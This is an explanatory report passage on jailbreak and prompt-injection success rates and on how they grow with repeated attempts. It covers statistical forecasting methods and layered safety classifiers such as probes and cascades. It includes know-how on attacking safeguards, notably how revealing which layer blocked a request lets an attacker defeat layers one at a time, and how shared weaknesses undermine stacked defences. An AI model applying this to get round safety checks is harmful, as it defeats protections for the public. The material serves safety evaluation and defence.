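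Which of the three models was easiest to break depended on how many of the panel's five votes Franco required to count a success. When one vote was enough, it was Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 10.4% to Fable 5.1's 9.9%. When four were required, it was Fable 5.1, at 8.2% to Opus 4.8's 5.8%. The panel saw only answers that the first grader had marked as harmful, so it could remove false successes but couldn't find real ones that the first grader had missed.

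### Attacks spread over a conversation

In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, an early refusal in a conversation helps the defender. In practice, attacks on many models succeed more often over several turns than in a single message. For the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

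| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A customer choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would pick GPT-5.4 based on the single-message rate but Nova 2 Lite based on the multi-turn rate, which was the lowest of all 15 models. The single messages and the conversations used different attacks, so the extra turns can't fully explain any difference between the two rates. The two Grok rows are a cleaner comparison because they show the same model under the same tests, with and without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning halved its multi-turn rate.

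Cisco's work drew wider attention in July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the company's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the May report's result for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which covers every category in Cisco's multi-turn test. If that is its source, the figure is not specific to biological weapons and doesn't apply to any of the three chatbots in the story.

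### Success rates against AI agents

Some of the clearest measurements of attack success at different numbers of attempts come from *system cards*, in which developers report their tests of a model. These measurements cover prompt injection against *agents*, models that act for a user by browsing, writing code or operating a computer. The attacker is a third party rather than the user, but still needs only one success.

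The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Against Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were as high as 92%. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. These estimates are close to the Opus 4.5 result at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because the 4.7% averages easy and hard cases, and mostly hard ones remain after the first few attempts.

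The type of task matters as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

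Few developers publish enough to allow such comparisons across companies. VentureBeat later surveyed safety documents and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on two others. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and VentureBeat found no multi-attempt results from Google or Meta.

Anthropic's later models are much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. It also reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, because the number of attempts is different and the test may be too. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes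 could still mean a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Even a much longer run of failures leaves some doubt. After 6,000 injection attempts failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) thought that developers' training against such attacks was making the attacks much harder. Willison still advised against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. If the attempts are treated as a random sample, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000, and that bound applies only to attackers like those who took part.

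Progress against prompt injection also doesn't guarantee progress against misuse by the user. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

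## How success grows with the number of attempts

In the best-of-N experiment, GPT-4o had given no harmful answer to 51% of the requests after 100 attempts at each, 26% after 1,000 and 11% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts only about halved the share of requests without a harmful answer. If every request had the same chance of success, the share would have fallen from 51% to about 0.1% between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

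This is close to a *power law*, in which the unbroken share shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the number of attempts grows by a fixed factor. Exponential decay is much faster, because the share shrinks by a fixed factor each time the attacker adds a fixed number of attempts. Anyone who wants to predict the result of 10,000 attempts from a test of 100 has to know which kind of curve the share follows.

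### Where the power law comes from

For any one request, the chance that N independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalysed the best-of-N data and confirmed that individual requests behave this way. Yet for most of the models, the average over all 159 requests followed a power law, which seems inconsistent with exponential decline. Strictly, the power law describes the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which almost equals the unbroken share once that share is small. The same pattern appears when small language models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, so it isn't specific to jailbreaks.

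The contradiction disappears once p varies between requests. After N attempts, a request with p well above 1/N has almost certainly succeeded and one with p well below 1/N almost certainly hasn't, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. As N grows, 1/N approaches zero, and how fast the unbroken share falls depends on how many requests have p close to zero.

To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success chances across requests, so that f(p) dp is the share of requests with a chance between p and p + dp. The unbroken share is the average of (1 − p)^N, which is the integral of (1 − p)^N f(p) over all values of p. Suppose that near zero f(p) is close to C p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np then takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u),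 which doesn't depend on N. Mathematicians write this last integral as Γ(b), the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The result, for large N, is:

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse, so the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success chances near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1. If the chances are spread evenly near zero, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the share of unbroken requests to a tenth of what it was. If the chances become denser towards zero, b is smaller. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve that share.

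For one model in the data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, the share of requests still unbroken fell faster than any power law allows. The attack broke this model on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the decline.

It is less clear why success chances cluster near zero in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who design benchmarks deliberately mix easy and hard items, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report tidy patterns. If so, the exponent partly describes the benchmark. It also describes an average over many requests, while an attacker who wants one particular answer faces the exponential curve for that request, without knowing its p.

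### Predicting many attempts from few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the power law into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α takes the place of b, and the formula becomes:

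ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

For example, if α = 0.3 and β = 3, the average chance of success on one attempt is α/(α + β), or about 9%. The ratio of gamma functions is about 1.34, so ASR@100 is about 66% and ASR@10,000 is about 92%. If every request had the same 9% chance, 100 attempts at each would succeed on more than 99.9% of requests.

The growth is slow because each failure is evidence that the request is hard. Under the same assumptions, a request that has failed n times has an average success chance of α/(α + β + n) on the next attempt. That chance is about 1 in 11 on the first attempt and about 1 in 344 after 100 failures. An attacker who has failed 100 times needs roughly 900 more attempts for an even chance of success.

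Suppose the developer improves the safeguard so that every request's chance of success per attempt falls to a tenth of what it was. In a test with one attempt per request, the success rate would fall from 9% to 0.9%. But ASR@10,000 would fall only from 92% to about 83%, because 10,000 attempts would now succeed about as often as 1,000 did before. The attacker would need ten times as many attempts to get the same result, which matters if attempts take much time or money. The developer would have to cut every request's chance of success about 400-fold to bring ASR@10,000 down to 50%.

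A different improvement could do worse on the one-attempt test but much better against a persistent attacker. If the developer made the safeguards impossible to bypass for a randomly chosen half of the requests and left the rest unchanged, the one-attempt rate would fall only to 4.5%, but ASR@10,000 would fall to about 46% and could never exceed 50%. A developer who compared the two improvements on single attempts would therefore choose the one that protects less against a persistent attacker.

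To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that worked best in most of the tests then starts from the measured success rate and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the basic formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. This method is less accurate because it predicts no chance of success for any request that had none in the first 100 attempts. Feng and colleagues have released SABER as free software.

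SABER's remaining errors were mostly underestimates. Its predicted success rate was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Many of the true rates were above 90%, where there is little room for error in percentage points.

The same study shows why a one-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random variation of the text had a lower success rate on the first attempt than a trained attack model, but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the attack model, as judged by the same grader. The attack with the larger α gains faster. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

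The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that the random variation attack would reach a 95% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B after about 466 attempts, and it took 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382 attempts, and it took 320.

A common shortcut is to plot the measured success rates on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this often goes wrong because the points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. In the paper's tests, the line sometimes rose above a success rate of 100%. A small test can also mislead because the curve's slope may change at higher numbers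 of attempts. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9 × N^(−0.6) + 0.1 × N^(−0.1). A line through the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 1.8% of requests will survive 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 4.3%. The second term is the smaller one at 10 attempts but accounts for nearly all of the survivors at 10,000.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, but they make more attempts at the requests that have yielded the fewest successes. After thousands of attempts, the result depends on how the hardest requests are distributed, and whether a request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time makes almost no difference. Testing every request equally therefore wastes most of the attempts on easier requests. The combined method predicted success rates better than earlier methods on mathematics, programming and jailbreak data, though they couldn't easily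 separate the benefit of the uneven testing from that of the better fit.

### When growth becomes exponential

The power law depends on some requests being almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out what happens when an attack is strong enough to leave none. Their formula for large N has an extra factor:

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ K × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

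Here K is a constant, and μ depends on the most resistant requests. If some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If every request has at least some minimum chance of success, μ is approximately that minimum when it is small, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. The exponent ν depends on how many requests have a chance of success near the minimum.

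The table compares four illustrative cases. The second is the SABER example, and the last combines that example with a minimum success chance of 1 in 1,000.

| Success chances across requests (illustrative) | ASR@1 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every request | 9.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Varied, with many near zero | 9.1% | 83% | 92% |
| Varied, and all ten times lower | 0.9% | 66% | 83% |
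| Varied, but none below 1 in 1,000 | 9.2% | 94% | over 99.99% |

At 100 attempts, the minimum chance would raise the success rate only from about 66% to 70%. With 159 requests, a tester could easily mistake that difference for noise. Test results can therefore fit a power law well without showing that the success rate will soon approach 100%.

Halder and colleagues compared plain harmful requests with two published attacks on small Llama and OLMo models. Success grew as a power law with the number of attempts when no attack was used, and exponentially under a strong enough attack. A more capable model, which they label GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law under attack, while Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from it. Whether an attack is strong enough thus depends on the model, and after many attempts the same attack may still fail on some requests to one model but succeed on all of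 them with another.

Biroli disputes both the power law and the crossover. In experiments on two small Qwen models, the exponent didn't settle at a fixed value. For one model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli attributes this to the logarithms of the success chances following a bell curve, which makes extremely small chances rarer than a beta distribution implies. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast that uses a fixed exponent from a small test will understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. SABER's errors were mostly in that direction, which is consistent with a rising exponent.

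Biroli fitted both kinds of distribution to tests of up to 100 attempts, then used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000. The bell-curve predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta predictions by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. The bell curve still predicted better when Biroli used a stricter grader. However, the absolute numbers depended heavily on the grader. One grader marked 4.4% of the answers harmful and the other 0.3%, and people who checked the answers the first grader had marked harmful agreed with only 14% of its judgments.

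Biroli points out that any finite set of requests will eventually produce a crossover to an exponential curve. Once the attack has almost certainly broken every request but the hardest, the average follows that request's curve, which is exponential. In Biroli's data, small random subsets of the 400 requests turned exponential early and larger subsets later, as expected if set size causes the crossover. The same explanation could account for Llama 3 8B, since a larger set might have included requests that the attack couldn't break in the time allowed.

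These findings don't rule out a real minimum success chance under a strong attack. Biroli's main experiments used random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues used attacks designed to find what works. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the strong attacks on much larger sets of requests to see whether the turn to exponential growth comes later.

Biroli also compares two models that resist typical requests equally well but differ in how much the difficulty of breaking them varies from request to request. The model with more variation does worse against a few attempts but better against very many, because some requests are extraordinarily hard to break. This is an advantage only if the hardest requests are also the most dangerous, and not if the model can't be talked into insults but will eventually help with a weapon.

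### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

So far N has counted attempts at each request in a fixed set. A company with millions of users has a different problem, because each user may word a request differently and one unusual wording may work far better than the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small sample of inputs to predict how bad the worst of a much larger set will be.

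They begin with the elicitation probability of each input in the sample. Q(n) is the level that only one input in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n inputs. They find that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power law in n. To forecast Q(n), they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare those scores are. They extend the line to larger n and convert the result back into a probability. They call this the *Gumbel-tail method*, after a distribution that statisticians use for the largest values in big samples. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares it to estimating the temperature deep in a lake from the pattern at shallower depths.

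An invented example shows how quickly the risk can rise. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in inputs, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 inputs once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

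To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 different queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

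Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, a margin that would include a forecast of 1% when the actual risk was 10%. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Underestimates are usually more serious than overestimates in a safety forecast. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous.

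The probability that a model gives one exact answer is a poor estimate of the probability that it gives useful help, since it can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating many answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for key information. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual worst case, although the probabilities also covered a narrower range.

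They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when every input gets a single answer. This chance can be high even when each input is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 50,000 chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%. Blocking a few of those inputs would barely lower it.

### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

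All of these forecasts depend on estimates of small probabilities, and measuring those directly takes many answers. If an input produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester has to generate about 100,000 answers to see ten harmful ones. Two studies from 2026 found ways to estimate these probabilities from fewer answers.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if asked many times. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27%, and for Olmo 3 7B from 0.3% to 18%.

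Their more efficient method is *importance sampling*. The researchers adjust the model's internal processing to make a less safe version, generate answers from it, and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable under the less safe version as under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The average of these corrected counts estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. The less safe version has to resemble the original closely, or a few answers with huge corrections will dominate the average, so the researchers search for the adjustment that keeps the estimates most stable. Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

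Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also use a less safe version in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. The blended model chooses each token using a weighted average of the two models' scores. Harmful answers are common when the less safe version has most of the weight and become rarer as the original's weight increases. The logarithm of their frequency falls along a roughly straight line, which the researchers extend to the point where the original has all the weight.

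The test used Qwen 3 4B and requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of them it would answer at least once in 100,000 samples. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, sorting requests into two groups is easier than estimating their exact probabilities, and the straight line was observed in one small model, without a theory to explain it.

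Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a developer can use them but outside testers of a closed service can't. Developers also have good reason to use them, because they often have less safe versions of their models left over from training. Angell and colleagues tested their method only on single messages to models that don't reason before answering, but they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and conversations.

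### Where extrapolation breaks down

Every method in this section assumes that later attempts come from the same source as the earlier ones, which isn't true of an adaptive attacker. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. An adaptive attacker can succeed far more often than these methods predict. No curve fitted to the results of blind attempts against circuit breakers would have predicted the complete success of the trained adaptive attack.

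Adaptive attacks may not follow the same kind of curve. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack, including some that improve their attempts step by step, and measures the attacker's effort in computing resources instead of attempts. It describes the results with a saturating exponential, which rises fast and then levels off. Fitting that curve to early results leads to a forecast of a ceiling, even where a power law fitted to the same results would forecast slow progress towards 100%.

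A forecast can be wrong if the inputs change, even when nobody is adapting their attacks. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the rewordings more effective. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. In one case, Phi-4's chance rose from about one in a million to 19%. A measured probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a user who has never heard of jailbreaks may happen to use another that is much more likely to produce a harmful answer.

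Forecasts over many wordings work better. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. Real users will make requests that the tester never thought of. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one grader, and that all the predictions may change with different requests.

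The hardest problem is estimating the lowest success chances, because a finite number of attempts can't distinguish a tiny chance from zero. Suppose 10,000 attempts at each of 160 requests produce no success on 16 of them. If each of those 16 had a success chance of one in ten million per attempt, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no success in all 160,000 attempts at them. A chance of exactly zero would produce the same result. But an attacker, or a large population of users, making 100 million attempts at one of these requests would almost certainly succeed if its chance were one in ten million, and would never succeed if it were zero.

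The tester's choice of curve determines, without evidence, whether any request is predicted to stay safe however often it is tried. SABER uses a beta distribution, which gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so it always predicts that every request will succeed after enough attempts. The simple method that SABER outperformed treats every request without an observed success as permanently safe. SABER was far more accurate over a tenfold extrapolation, but that doesn't show which assumption is better for a public service that handles billions of queries. SABER's average error of 1.66 points is for predictions of 1,000 attempts per request, Biroli tested the beta distribution at up to 10,000, and Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 in the number of inputs.

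## Adding classifiers to refusal training

With refusal training alone, a harmful answer gets out whenever the model fails to refuse. Companies that run the most capable models now add classifiers, which can block a harmful exchange even after the model has started to comply. If the model and the classifiers failed independently, the chance of an attack getting past all of them would be the product of their individual failure rates, so a few mediocre checks would together make a very strong safeguard. Real layers share weaknesses, which can cancel most of that gain.

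### How a request passes through the layers

An *input classifier* reads the request before the model writes anything and blocks it if it looks harmful enough. Otherwise the request goes to the model, which may refuse it. If the model answers, another classifier monitors the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic built. At every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more information, but users want to read answers as they appear, and the system can't take back text it has already shown.

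An *exchange classifier* reads the request and the answer together, because the same paragraph can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another.

A classifier that can judge difficult cases is itself a large model, and running it on every exchange takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore often use a *cascade*, in which a smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a system. Fast classifiers first decide whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model determines what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses, and the system blocks answers in the high-risk categories. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activity. When they detect signs of upcoming harmful content, the system pauses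 the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model can handle it instead. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the stronger model, detect a cybersecurity request. An ordinary user whose request was flagged by mistake still gets some help, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can and will provide.

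In a simple two-stage cascade, a harmful exchange gets through if the cheap first classifier fails to escalate it or if the expensive second one clears it. If each stage misses, for example, 1% of the harmful exchanges it sees, the cascade misses about 2%, which is worse than running the expensive classifier on everything. Developers use the first stage to save money, so they set it to escalate far more exchanges than they expect to block.

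### What independent layers would achieve

Layers do back each other up when any one of them can block an exchange by itself. Suppose there are n such layers, each of which fails on a given attempt with probability p, and that their failures are independent. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability p^n. Over N independent attempts:

P(at least one bypass in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

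For example, if three layers each miss one attempt in a hundred and their misses are independent, all three miss the same attempt once in a million. An attacker who makes a million attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker would reach an even chance of success after 69 attempts against one layer and after about 693,000 against all three.

If one attempt in 10,000 exploits a weakness that all three layers share, the chance of a bypass on each attempt rises from 0.000001 to about 0.000101, and 99% of bypasses come through the shared weakness. The attacker then has an even chance of at least one bypass after about 6,900 attempts, and is practically certain of one after a million.

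| Layers, each missing 1% (illustrative) | 10,000 attempts, independent layers | 10,000 attempts, with shared weakness | 1,000,000 attempts, independent layers | 1,000,000 attempts, with shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 64% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 63% | 1.0% | over 99.99% |

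If the layers are independent, adding a fourth that misses 1% of attempts makes the attacker's task a hundred times longer. If the fourth layer shares the weakness of the other three, it adds only about 70 attempts to the 6,900. If it has the same 1% miss rate but lacks the weakness, the figure rises to about 686,000. A developer with three layers should therefore care much more about how a new one differs from the others than about its average accuracy.

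### Why layers fail together

Classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. If a developer generates all the training data from one list of rules and one collection of known attacks, every classifier trained on it may miss an attack unlike anything in that data. Many classifiers are also adapted from the same family of language models, so they may misclassify the same inputs. In the extreme case, three layers that all miss the same 1% of attempts protect no better than one.

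*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic researchers, measured some of this overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from *red-teaming*, in which people try to break a system with its developer's permission. It compared two classifiers adapted from language models with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the protected model. The two language-model classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly to each other than the probe and the larger classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. The probe had learned from the same kind of data as the others, so reading a different signal was enough to make its mistakes less similar to theirs.

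A probe also adds very little computation, because it reuses what the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, their comparison used recorded attacks, so it did not include attackers who were adapting to the probe.

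Tests of deployed systems offer some evidence that classifiers catch what the model misses. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model to give biological help it should have refused, but the reasoning classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. When a company improves the model instead of the classifiers, the benefit depends on which attacks the classifiers already block. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%. If the classifiers miss the same fraction of what remains, the whole system now lets through about a fifth as many requests, but if they already blocked the attacks that Astra newly refuses, the system is no stronger than before.

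Sometimes the layers share a weakness in the software that connects them. During red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues organised, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Better training would not have helped, because the classifier had worked.

### What a block reveals

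Multiplying the layers' failure rates assumes that the attacker must get past them all at once and learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If the system reveals which layer blocked a request, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. In the illustrative example with three independent layers, one success takes a million attempts on average. An attacker who could solve each layer separately would need about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. That is the best case for the attacker, because a change that gets past one layer may undo progress on another. Still, the difference is large enough that even partial information is worth hiding.

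OpenAI deliberately gave this information to the four private organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. They could see blocking decisions at different stages, and OpenAI reports that this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than ordinary access would have done. Giving testers this information is useful because the company hears about the weak points first. A company can show everyone else the same message whichever layer blocked the request, but then an honest user who is blocked by mistake gets no hint about what caused the block.

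### False positives add up too

Each layer that can block an exchange by itself adds its own false positives. Three layers that each block 0.1% of harmless requests will together block up to 0.3%. Adding layers is still worthwhile when they are independent, because the chance of bypassing all of them is the product of the chances of bypassing each one. Making a single classifier or refusal training stricter usually blocks more harmless requests for the same reduction in bypasses.

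Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution. It gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a larger margin than those of earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. OpenAI's recent models show a similar tradeoff. OpenAI reports that on SecureBio's biology benchmark, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it failed to allow also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

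### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues named their classifiers after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes thousands of harmful and harmless examples based on the rules, and the developer trains the classifiers on these examples. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain.

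Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending a total of about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to use one technique to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

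To see what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier missed about one in four of the rest. The rate without safeguards was low because many participants had changed the questions until they no longer asked for the harmful information. Participants had also written their prompts to beat the full system, so the 14% rate is weak evidence of how refusal training would do against attacks designed for it.

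The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger on chemistry questions. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. However, the thousands of hours of human red-teaming tested the prototype, and the study reports none for the later version.

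### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, looking for a system that was robust and had a low refusal rate. The first was their own implementation of the earlier approach, with separate input and output classifiers. The second replaced both with a single exchange classifier. The third was a cascade, in which a small exchange classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a classifier three times the size. In the last, which they call production-grade, a probe screened all traffic and escalated about 5.5% to a larger classifier. For escalated exchanges, the system combined the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, so the probe affected the final decision as well as saving money.

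Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked each design, this time with eight questions. The researchers counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computing cost relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
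|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours of work. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and did not yield answers to all eight questions.

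The clearest result is that the production-grade classifiers need about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier and less than a twentieth of that of the first design. In the cascade, the small classifier used most of the remaining computing power because it had to read everything. A model one-third the size running on all traffic uses about three times as much computing power as the full-sized one running on a tenth of it, consistent with the 77% share that Cunningham and colleagues report for the first stage. Replacing that stage with a probe removes almost all of its computation.

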